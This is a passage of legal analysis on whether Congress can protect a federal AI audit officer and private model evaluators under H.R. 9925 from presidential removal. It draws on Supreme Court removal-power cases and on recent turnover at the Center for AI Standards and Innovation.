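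The justices sorted the Commission's powers into three groups: gathering and publishing information, filling out the statute through rules and advisory opinions, and enforcing the law through hearings and lawsuits. They held that the existing commissioners could keep only the "investigative and informative" powers, because Congress could have given that work to one of its own committees. A lawsuit was "the ultimate remedy for a breach of the law" and part of the President's duty to execute it. Rulemaking also required an officer, because it was so closely tied to administering the law.

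*Buckley* was about appointments, but Roberts used its distinction in *Slaughter* to explain which bodies the President need not control. Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions," he wrote for the Supreme Court, but may not "foist those agencies upon the President." This probably leaves only a small category of agencies that can be independent. The D.C. Circuit had read *Humphrey's Executor* as counting only investigations, reports and recommendations to Congress as quasi-legislative work. It suggested that the case might cover only agencies with "purely advisory functions," and gave the Commission on Civil Rights as a possible example.

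Suppose Congress created an AI audit office that could test frontier models, question developers' staff and report its findings to Congress. The office's head would probably have no executive power, so Congress could protect her from removal even by the President. *Buckley* also recognizes that Congress may need a way to compel people to give it information. But the office should not have the power to sue for documents, because the justices treated discretion to seek a court's help as an enforcement power. It would be safer for a congressional committee to subpoena the documents.

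If Congress barred the sale of any model that had not passed the office's audit, the auditors might run the same tests and write the same report, but a failing grade would then keep a company's product off the market. Roberts wrote that an agency carrying out a congressional mandate against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it." The auditors could not keep their removal protection by rarely failing a model. Gwynne Wilcox, a member of the labor board whom President Trump had fired, argued that the board rarely wrote rules. The D.C. Circuit answered that a court must consider the powers an agency has, even if the agency seldom uses them.

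Congress could also have the auditor report to the Secretary, who would decide whether to act. *Buckley*'s reasoning does not directly cover this arrangement, because the auditor would be helping the executive instead of Congress. But if her findings were not binding, she might have too little authority to be an officer, and the civil service rules for employees could protect her. Her protection would be less secure if the Secretary had to accept her findings unless they were clearly wrong, because she would have some control over the result.

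The design easiest to protect may also be the least effective. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, criticized the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan because a developer could hire an auditor, open its records and perhaps still ignore the auditor's advice. Similarly, H.R. 9925 requires a developer to report how it will respond to an IVO's recommendations but sets no specific penalty for failing to carry them out. The Under Secretary might fill that gap by rule. An office that reported only to Congress would have to rely on publicity and the possibility of a new law.

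### The Comptroller General

Congress already has an auditor whom the President cannot fire. The Comptroller General heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending and evaluates programs for Congress. The President nominates the Comptroller General from names that congressional leaders recommend, and the Senate confirms the nominee for a 15-year term. Only Congress can remove the Comptroller General, by impeachment or by a joint resolution based on listed causes such as inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

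H.R. 9925 would have the Comptroller General report every year on the market for IVOs, including their independence from the AI industry. The report could recommend changes in the law but would bind nobody, so it would raise no constitutional difficulty. A legislator who wanted stronger audits might be tempted to have the GAO test the models and decide which were safe enough to release.

The Supreme Court's *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) would prevent the second part of that plan. A 1985 deficit law required the Comptroller General to prepare a report listing the cuts to each program needed to meet the year's deficit target. The President then had to order those cuts "without the slightest variation." Chief Justice Warren Burger rejected the argument by the law's defenders that the Comptroller General's task was essentially mechanical. He wrote that it required judgment about the facts and interpretation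 of the statute, which he considered "the very essence" of executing a law. It made no difference that Congress had called the document a report, because the President had to obey it.

Burger reasoned that because Congress could remove the Comptroller General, it would in effect control how the law was executed. If Congress disliked how officials carried out a law, it could respond only by passing a new one. It could not keep control through an officer who had reason to fear removal by Congress.

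Justice Byron White argued in dissent that the fear was unrealistic. Congress could remove the Comptroller General only for a listed cause, after a hearing, and by a joint resolution that had either the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Justice John Paul Stevens, who agreed with the result for different reasons, found no evidence that Congress had ever threatened a Comptroller General over policy. Burger answered that the Constitution's structure could not depend on how well an officer got along with Congress. He also thought words such as "inefficiency" were broad enough to let Congress remove someone for "any number of actual or perceived transgressions of the legislative will."

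That last argument is hard to reconcile with *Humphrey's Executor*, in which nearly the same words protected a commissioner from the President. Stevens pointed out that everybody considered FTC commissioners independent even though the President could remove them for such causes. But Burger's broader point is that Congress may not remove an officer who executes the law, except by impeachment, however narrow the listed causes are.

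The GAO could therefore test a model and tell Congress that it was dangerous, but a failing report could not automatically block the model or force the Secretary to block it. Even a waiting period would need careful drafting, because if a developer could not release a model until the GAO finished its report, the GAO could stop the release by never finishing. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the developer release the model after a fixed period, whether or not the report was ready.

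The remedy in *Bowsher* is also useful to drafters. In the accounting-board case, the justices removed the members' job protection and left the Board its powers. In *Bowsher*, they left Congress's removal power alone and took away the Comptroller General's power over the budget, partly because the 1985 law provided a substitute procedure in case a court struck down the original one.

An AI audit law could include a similar provision. If a court held that the office's head could not have both removal protection and the power to block a release, she would keep the protection, and the Secretary would decide what to do about her findings. Without that provision, a court would be more likely to strike the protection and leave her power in place, which Roberts described in *Slaughter* as the Court's usual approach.

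### Private evaluators

H.R. 9925 would have private companies do most of the close examination of models. A large developer would hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it was following its own safety framework. The largest developers would also need an IVO. The IVO could see unredacted records and question staff, and would have to report to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months.

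The people doing this work would probably not be officers, because they would hold no federal position and the government would neither appoint nor pay them. So the President's removal power would not apply to them.

But the President might still be able to put pressure on IVOs through their licenses. If he found an IVO too strict, he could ask the Under Secretary to revoke its license, which would end its work under the act. Congress could guard against that without conflicting with *Slaughter*, because an IVO is not one of the President's subordinates. A statute could let the Under Secretary revoke a license only for listed reasons, after a hearing and subject to appeal in court.

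The bill only partly limits the Under Secretary's power to revoke an IVO's license. It lists findings that *require* her to revoke, such as a loss of independence from the industry, but does not clearly forbid her to revoke for other reasons. Some of the listed findings are also open to argument. For example, she would have to revoke a license if new technology had made the IVO's methods obsolete, and in AI a President's allies could often make that claim. A complete list of grounds for revocation and a fair hearing might protect IVOs more reliably than a good-cause clause would protect the Under Secretary.

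The protection should not be too strong, though, because the possible loss of its license would be the main penalty for a careless IVO. The bill would make IVOs immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. Injured people and the families of those killed could sue only for willful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

IVOs could also face pressure from the companies that pay them. An Illinois law has developers hire their own auditors, and Bullock predicts that these auditors would compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He thinks federal rules on licensing and conflicts of interest could prevent this. Under H.R. 9925, the Under Secretary would write those rules, so private evaluators would depend on an official whose own job might not be secure.

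Congress also cannot give these companies the government's power to decide. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a system in which boards of producers proposed minimum prices, because a government commission could reject or change them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it allowed a private company to help calculate the charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies, because the federal agency kept the final decision. Under these cases, private companies can measure and recommend if a public official makes the final decision.

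H.R. 9925 mostly respects that limit, because an IVO could not itself stop a model. The constitutional risk would be much greater if a developer needed an IVO's certificate to release a model. A developer that was refused one could argue that Congress had given a private company the government's power to forbid. The law would be safer if a federal official could review the refusal before it took effect. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit temporarily barred the private body that polices stockbrokers from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the expulsion.

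The official who reviewed an IVO's refusals would exercise executive power, so the usual questions about whether Congress can restrict her removal would apply. Congress can shield the people who run the tests from the President's control, but hiring a contractor does not by itself shield the final decision.

### The government as buyer and promoter

The government's own interests give supporters of protection a good argument. Federal agencies buy and use frontier models, and administrations promote the American companies that make them. Suppose the Defense Department had built part of its operations around a model that the AI director then found dangerous. Her report would embarrass the department and might delay its plans. The White House would have reasons unrelated to the evidence for wanting a different finding.

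Events in June 2026 suggest that those reasons can be hard to separate from a genuine concern about safety. The Commerce Department used export controls to stop the AI company Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. According to Bullock, in practice this required the company to withdraw the model from the public. He writes that much of the online commentary speculated about the administration's motives, and he criticizes the lack of due process for the company. He does not say the motives were improper, and he leaves open whether the order was wise. A public finding from an official whom the White House could not easily fire would have given outsiders a better basis for judging the order.

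This differs from the conflict of interest in *Morrison*, however. An official who buys an unsafe model may have made a mistake but, unlike the people an independent counsel investigated, is not a criminal suspect. The government also buys aircraft and medicines while regulating their safety. If being a customer were enough to justify removal protection, Congress could protect the head of almost any safety agency, and *Slaughter* would have little effect. A defender of presidential control could add that Congress has milder remedies, such as separating the people who buy models from those who review them and forbidding reviewers to hold shares in AI companies.

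*Buckley* also weakens the argument from self-interest. Defenders of the election commission said that if the President appointed all its members, they would be overseeing his own reelection campaign. The justices accepted that the worry was reasonable, but held that such fears, "however rational," did not justify departing from the Constitution's design. A President has at least as direct an interest in his own reelection as in the success of a model his government has bought.

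Supporters of protection can reply that *Buckley* concerned appointments, and that the Constitution has detailed rules for appointments but almost none for removal. They can add that the Court upheld the independent counsel twelve years later, partly because the conflict of interest was real. The distinction between appointment and removal is fair, but it may not persuade the present majority, which has found a general removal power in Article II despite the lack of detailed rules.

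The conflict-of-interest argument would be much stronger for an inspector who examined only the government's own use of AI. The inspector could check whether an agency had tested a model before relying on it, or whether officials had hidden an accident. Like the independent counsel, this inspector would investigate the government rather than private businesses, and without such an inspector the executive branch would be checking itself. The comparison with the independent counsel would still be imperfect because the inspector's post would be permanent and might cover many agencies. The President would also have a strong claim to manage his own departments, especially the military.

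H.R. 9925 would not create such an inspector, and its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government." The bill would also let a developer delay publishing its safety report on a model deployed in secret for national security reasons, if the developer gave the report to the Under Secretary. The theft of such a model's weights would still be a reportable incident, but a disaster caused by the government's own lawful use of the model might not be.

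## What a good-cause clause would shield

Suppose Congress amends H.R. 9925 so that only the Secretary of Commerce may fire the Under Secretary for AI Security, and only for good cause. Congress also adds the review clause drafted earlier, which lets the Secretary reverse the Under Secretary's decisions, and a court upholds both provisions. A company then applies for a license as an independent verification organization. Most of its income last year came from consulting for one large developer, and the Under Secretary concludes that the company would not judge that developer's models honestly. The Secretary orders her to grant the license anyway, and she refuses.

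### Reversing the Under Secretary or firing her

The Secretary can reverse her and grant the license himself, but he would first have to find that the company is independent of the AI industry, as the bill requires, and publish his reasons. If a rival evaluator persuaded a court to hear a challenge, the judge would want to know why the Secretary had rejected his own specialist's finding. Without the review clause, his power to overrule her would be in doubt.

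It is harder to say whether the Secretary can fire her for refusing. She would argue that the statute requires her own finding, which she cannot honestly make, and that the Secretary does not need her signature because he can make the finding himself. He would answer that a subordinate must carry out a lawful instruction. He might add that consulting income does not prove bias, so a reasonable official could have granted the license.

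Her position would get much worse if she kept resisting after he reversed her decision. Sending the company its license would then require no judgment, so if she refused, or hid the file from him, she would be disobeying an instruction she plainly had to follow. Almost any good-cause clause would let him fire her for that.

The Secretary might instead take her side. The President could then fire him without giving a reason, because the clause does not cover the Secretary, and a new Secretary could overrule her the same day. Richard Nixon got rid of Archibald Cox in a similar way in 1973, and it did Nixon great political damage.

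### What the wording of the clause would change

The Supreme Court's most direct statement on firing an officer for disobedience concerns the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Congress had let the President remove the agency's Director only "for cause", without listing the reasons that would qualify. In *Collins v. Yellen*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2021) considered an argument that this protection was only modest, because the President could fire a Director for disobeying any lawful order, including one about policy.

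Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, accepted much of that. He wrote that disobeying an order "is generally regarded as 'cause' for removal", and that the bare phrase seemed to leave the President more freedom than the wording in earlier cases. But the Court struck the clause down because it reasoned that the President must also be able to remove an agency head whose policy views differ from his, or in whom he has lost confidence. That reasoning concerned the single head of an agency, so it does not settle whether Congress may protect an officer who works under a Secretary.

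Five years later, in *Cook*, the Court set a "substantial threshold" for the same two words in the Federal Reserve's statute. The meaning of "cause" therefore depends partly on the office, and the phrases that Congress has used elsewhere give only rough guidance:

| Wording | Office | What the Court or its members have indicated | Would refusing the license be cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" | Federal Trade Commission | A difference over policy is not enough | Probably not, if she examined the evidence and refused honestly |
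| "Good cause, physical disability, mental incapacity" or a similar impairment | Independent counsel | Misconduct counts; *Collins* treats this wording as stricter than a bare "for cause" | Unclear |
| "Such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service" | Patent judges | Four justices thought it covered a judge who consistently ignores instructions | Less likely for one refusal than for several |
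| "For cause" and nothing more | Federal Housing Finance Agency; Federal Reserve | Disobedience generally counts, but a Federal Reserve governor must be unfit for the post | Probably, outside the Federal Reserve |

The traditional list of causes would also probably entitle the Under Secretary to a hearing, even though H.R. 9925 sets no term for her. The words "good cause" alone might not entitle her to one. *Cook* required notice and a chance to respond for an official with a fixed term, but the 1903 precedent the Supreme Court relied on applies the same rule where a statute specifies the causes for removal, and the government conceded this at oral argument.

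Congress could reduce the uncertainty by defining the phrase:

> Good cause means inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance in office, or refusal to carry out a lawful written order of the Secretary. A finding that the Under Secretary makes in good faith on the evidence is not good cause, whether or not the Secretary reverses it.

The first sentence gives the Secretary the kind of supervision that Scalia assumed in his *Morrison* dissent. The second protects the officer's judgment about the evaluator. A supporter of presidential control would object to the second sentence, because the Secretary would have to keep working with an officer whose judgment he no longer trusted. His power to reverse her decisions would only partly meet this objection, because he can reverse only the decisions he notices.

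### Whether the President can fire her directly

The amendment says that only the Secretary may fire the Under Secretary, but the President might claim the power for himself. In *Aviel v. Gor* (2025), a federal trial judge in Washington, D.C., rejected such a claim. Sara Aviel was president of the Inter-American Foundation, a small federal agency that makes grants in Latin America and the Caribbean. A board whose members need Senate confirmation directs the Foundation and appoints its president.

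In February 2025 staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting office, told Aviel that they planned to dismiss almost all her employees and end almost all grants. She asked for their requests in writing so she could check whether they were legal. On February 26 a White House aide fired her by email. Two days later the White House named Pete Marocco an acting board member. He could not get into the Foundation's building, so he held a board meeting outside, as the only member present, and voted to make himself the Foundation's acting president.

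Judge Loren AliKhan ruled that neither Marocco nor President Trump had lawfully removed Aviel. Marocco was not validly on the board, because the law on temporary appointments excludes boards of this kind. Trump could not fire her because Congress had given the board the power to appoint her, and under *Hennen* the power to remove ordinarily belongs to whoever appoints. No good-cause clause protected Aviel. Her board could have fired her, and her lawyers accepted that the President could fire the board's members.

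The government's fallback argument was that once the board was gone, Aviel had to answer to the President. AliKhan replied that the President could then escape the rule by firing an officer's superiors first. In June 2025 two of three appeals judges had also thought that only the board could remove Aviel. The third, Neomi Rao, agreed that the board had that power but saw nothing that made it exclusive. In her view, firing an officer for defying the President's directives was "within the heartland of the Article II power".

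The Supreme Court's broad statements in *Slaughter* about the President's subordinates strengthen Rao's view, but the justices have not yet applied them to an official appointed by a department head. Shortly after *Slaughter*, as Executive Functions reported, they declined to let the government remove Shira Perlmutter, the register of copyrights, while her case continued. The Librarian of Congress appoints the register, but the White House had fired Perlmutter directly. That interim order does not resolve her case, which is unusual because of the Library's close ties to Congress. For now, *Hennen* and *Aviel* favor the Under Secretary.

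The President would have an easier route at Commerce than he had at the Foundation. The law on temporary appointments covers department heads, so he could replace an uncooperative Secretary with an acting one. Lawyers disagree, though, about whether that law applies when the President created the vacancy by firing someone. The acting Secretary could immediately reverse the Under Secretary's decisions but would still need good cause to fire her. If the President could fire her himself, he would presumably argue that the clause did not bind him.

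### The trade-off between review and protection

The more freely the Secretary can reverse the Under Secretary's decisions, the more likely the good-cause clause is to survive in court, but the less it protects those decisions. If he can reverse everything she does, she is plainly an inferior officer, but he can give the evaluator the license she refused. If her refusal is final, she comes close to being a principal officer, whom the Secretary could not appoint and the President could fire at will.

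As a middle position, Congress could let the Secretary overrule the Under Secretary freely on law and policy but require him to accept her findings of fact when the evidence reasonably supports them. The Coast Guard judges in *Edmond* were inferior officers under a somewhat similar rule, but a superior could take them off judicial duty without giving a reason. The good-cause clause would remove that kind of control over the Under Secretary, and a court might decide that limits on both removal and review left too little supervision. In this dispute, the limit on review would protect her well because whether a company depends on a developer's money is largely a question of fact.

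With full review, the clause protects the Under Secretary's job but not her decisions. That still has some value, because she would be in office when the company's license came up for review and could tell a congressional committee what she had found. She would also have less reason to soften an unwelcome finding before the Secretary saw it, knowing she could not be fired for it.

The protection would probably matter most in disputes of middling importance, where an aide might call the officer and hint that her job is at risk, but the Secretary would not want to sign a published reversal of her decision. If the White House cares enough about a license, the Secretary will sign the reversal anyway, and the officer needs no protection when nobody there cares. A regulator that handled dozens of licenses and many incident reports a year could have quite a few middling disputes.

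### Pressure without a firing

An administration that cannot fire an officer can still make it hard for her to do her work. Before the White House fired Aviel, an executive order had listed her agency for elimination as far as the law allowed and directed budget officials to reject funding requests that conflicted with that aim. DOGE staff told the Treasury Department, which handled some of the agency's finances, to cancel all the agency's contracts. By early March, Marocco and DOGE had sent layoff notices to 33 employees and ended nearly all the grants.

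Limited funding is one of several such pressures the Under Secretary would face. H.R. 9925 authorizes no money for her office, lets her charge only limited fees, and drops the June draft's higher pay for technical experts. Even with secure tenure, she could not check many evaluators if she had only six employees.

Reorganization threatens the officer's staff more than her legal duties. Because H.R. 9925 assigns the duties to her by title, the Secretary could not simply transfer them to a more agreeable official. The good-cause clause would not cover her engineers, however, and he could move them to another bureau or leave their posts empty when they resigned.

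The White House could also delay her rules. Under a 1993 executive order, departments send important regulations to the White House budget office before publishing them, and President Trump extended that review to independent agencies in February 2025. The review can normally take up to 90 days, and the bill gives her 180 days to issue her main rules, including time for public comment. A slow review could easily make her miss that deadline.

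In court she would depend on the Attorney General, who brings the penalty cases under the bill and could decline to. Justice Department lawyers would normally defend her rules too, and could do so weakly or not at all.

Congress could guard against some of this by letting the office keep its license fees, setting a minimum number of technical staff and requiring the Secretary to give reasons for moving them. These provisions would probably be safer in court than a limit on removal, because Congress has clear authority to fund offices and assign duties. But an administration determined to obstruct the office could still delay hiring and spending.

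### Turnover at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Commerce Department's existing AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, shows how much of this can happen without a dispute over good cause. The department created the center by reorganizing the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Two of the center's heads then left within months, and it has had no permanent head since.

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to anonymous sources in a Washington Post story reposted by Slashdot (2026). The sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration, and that some senior White House figures had not heard about his selection beforehand. Representative Ro Khanna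 (2026), a California Democrat, later wrote to the Secretary of Commerce that many people blamed Burns's removal on hostility toward Anthropic.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, replaced Burns and resigned after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the department confirmed his departure on July 20. Arvind Raman, who directs the parent agency, became the center's acting head, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center still had no permanent leader and that its staff were reporting to the White House.

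A good-cause clause would have helped Burns most. His earlier employer was publicly known when the department hired him, and having worked there is not misconduct. The government might have argued that his earlier job gave him a conflict of interest, but it would have had to do so openly, and he could have refused to leave. The clause might also have kept Burns from getting the job, because White House officials would probably have insisted on approving the appointment first if they had known they could not easily undo it.

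The clause could have helped Fall only if someone had threatened to fire him, because it does not stop an officer from resigning. It might not have covered Raman. In *Collins*, the justices held that a limit on removing the housing agency's Director did not protect an acting Director, because the statute did not clearly say so. An administration could therefore avoid H.R. 9925's clause by leaving the post vacant and using acting officials. The federal time limit on acting service would not prevent this, because it applies to posts that need Senate confirmation and this one does not. To close the gap, Congress would have to extend the protection to an acting Under Secretary or set a deadline for filling the post.

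The center also stopped publishing its research. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked two White House officials in *CAISI Letter* (2026) about reports that the center had orders to stop publishing its tests of frontier models. In August, Khanna raised the end of its publications on propaganda and censorship by Chinese models. If no statute required publication, an order to stop would have been lawful, and on the reasoning in *Collins*, refusing it could have been cause to fire even a protected director. A legal duty to publish would have done more for the center's independence than job security for its director.

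### Studies of independent agencies

Congress protected commissioners from removal because it believed this would improve their decisions. In her dissent from the Supreme Court's interim order in *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan described Congress's theory that knowledgeable people from both parties, whom the President could not fire without cause, would be likely to serve the public's long-term good.

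Political scientists have found that protected agencies still follow Presidents to a considerable extent. In 1982 Terry Moe found that the regulatory behavior of the National Labor Relations Board, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission shifted with the administration in power. In 1991 B. Dan Wood and Richard Waterman studied the output of seven federal agencies, some of them independent commissions, during the Carter and Reagan administrations. All seven responded to political control, and new appointments were the most important means, ahead of budgets and reorganizations.

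Removal protection could still have an effect despite these findings. A President who must wait for a vacancy gains control more slowly than one who can fire people, and neither study could observe the same agency with and without a good-cause clause. Congress also chooses which agencies to protect, so differences between agencies may come from the subjects they regulate. But the results suggest that the choice of Under Secretary would matter at least as much as her protection from removal. A Secretary who appointed someone close to the industry would have little reason to fire her, and the clause would then protect her from the next administration, possibly for many years, since she would have no fixed term.

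Research on central banks offers some evidence that legal protection can matter, at least where governments respect it. A 1992 study by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared central banks in 72 countries. Greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover of central bank governors was a better guide to inflation. A similar study of an AI regulator would be difficult because it has no measure of success as simple as inflation. Still, the result is a reason to watch how long the regulator's heads actually stay in office, as well as what protection the statute gives them.

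### Reinstatement and back pay

If the Secretary fired the Under Secretary, her replacement could license the evaluator the next day. A court that awarded her back pay two years later would not undo the license, so the value of the clause depends largely on whether she could stay in office while she sued.

In *Cook*, the government and Justice Clarence Thomas argued that courts could not order that a fired governor stay in office during the case. Even if the President had fired the governor for no reason, they said, a judge could only wait for the end of the case and perhaps award back pay. Roberts disagreed. He wrote that, historically, the courts that issued injunctions could not finally decide who held an office, but they could keep the person already in it from being pushed out while another court decided. He relied on nineteenth-century authority about public officers in general, so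 his reasoning should extend beyond the Federal Reserve. But he also said that the alternative would damage the central bank's independence, and the government could cite that remark to argue that his reasoning covers only the Federal Reserve.

*Wilcox* is less encouraging for fired officers. The justices let the government keep two officials out of office during their lawsuits, reasoning that the government would risk more harm if a removed officer kept using executive power than the officer would if kept out. But they also thought those removals were probably lawful, so an Under Secretary whose protection a court had already upheld would be in a better position.

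A fired Under Secretary would also have to show harm that money could not repair. Losing a salary is usually not enough. Aviel succeeded because she had lost the right to lead an agency that the administration was about to destroy. Another judge refused emergency relief to the head of a similar agency, partly because that agency faced no such immediate threat. The Under Secretary's office would survive her firing, so she would have to persuade the court that losing her statutory role was harm in itself. Several judges in Washington have accepted that argument. Congress could make her case easier by expressly authorizing reinstatement, as it did for the independent counsel.

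The inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies, have no good-cause clause, and their case shows the limits of a weaker protection. Since 2022 the law has required the President to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing one, with detailed reasons specific to the case. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 of them by email without that notice. Eight sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found the firings unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight, reasoning that the President could give the notice and lawfully fire them again 30 days later.

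Cook stayed in office even though her victory was also procedural. The President could try again, but he would still need a cause that a court could review. If Congress required only notice before the Under Secretary's removal, the President could remove her within a month, although senators would at least have that month to ask why.

### What a developer would gain by attacking the clause

Developers and evaluators could also challenge the clause to try to escape a decision by the Under Secretary. *Collins* makes that difficult. Shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac wanted to undo an agreement under which the companies had paid the Treasury nearly all their net worth above a set reserve. They won on the removal clause but did not get the agreement set aside. Alito reasoned that the Directors had been properly appointed, so an invalid limit on removing them did not make their actions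 void.

A challenger must instead show that the limit caused harm. Alito's two examples were a President who tries to fire the Director but fails because a court finds no cause, and a President who says publicly that he would fire the Director if the statute did not prevent it. The justices sent the case back for lower courts to decide whether anything like that had happened. Aaron Nielson (2021), appointed by the Court to defend the clause, noted that this requirement applies at least when a challenger wants relief for past actions. Yale Journal on Regulation's *What Collins v. Yellen Means for Administrative Law* called the remedy "watered-down".

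If the Under Secretary revoked an evaluator's license and nobody had tried to fire her, the evaluator would probably lose a challenge to the revocation, even if it proved that her removal protection was unconstitutional. The review clause would weaken its case further, because the Secretary could have restored the license and chose not to. The government made a related argument in *Collins*, that the President had kept control of the agreement through the Secretary of the Treasury.

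The officer's decisions would be most vulnerable if she made them after the Secretary had fired her and a court had reinstated her, even though reinstatement is the remedy that protects her best. If a higher court then struck down the clause, the evaluator could argue that only an invalid law had kept her in office. Justice Thomas wrote in his *Collins* concurrence that an official in that position would likely be acting without authority.

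A well-advised developer would instead attack the Under Secretary's appointment, arguing that she had too little supervision to be an inferior officer. *Collins* distinguishes defective appointments from invalid removal limits, and a challenger who can point to a defective appointment does not have to show that a President wanted to remove the officer. This is another reason for Congress to accept broad review by the Secretary, even though it reduces her independence.

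If a court struck down the removal clause, it would have to decide how much of the rest of the statute to strike down, a question known as severability. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that *Slaughter* left this question open for the FTC, along with the effect on the agency's existing rules and orders. If a court took the usual course and struck only the protection, the developer would face the same rules and licensing system, run by someone the administration could fire at will. That would greatly benefit a company with allies in the White House but could be dangerous for one without them.

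Justice Neil Gorsuch objected to that course in *Collins*, arguing that judges cannot know which provisions Congress would have kept, and Thomas quoted him with approval. If more justices agreed, a developer might persuade a court to suspend the Under Secretary's powers instead of her protection. A fallback provision like the one in the 1985 deficit law would avoid the uncertainty, but if it made her powers lapse, every developer that disliked the rules would have a reason to sue. Developers would have much less to gain if only her protection lapsed, but the whole loss from a successful suit would then fall on the Under Secretary.
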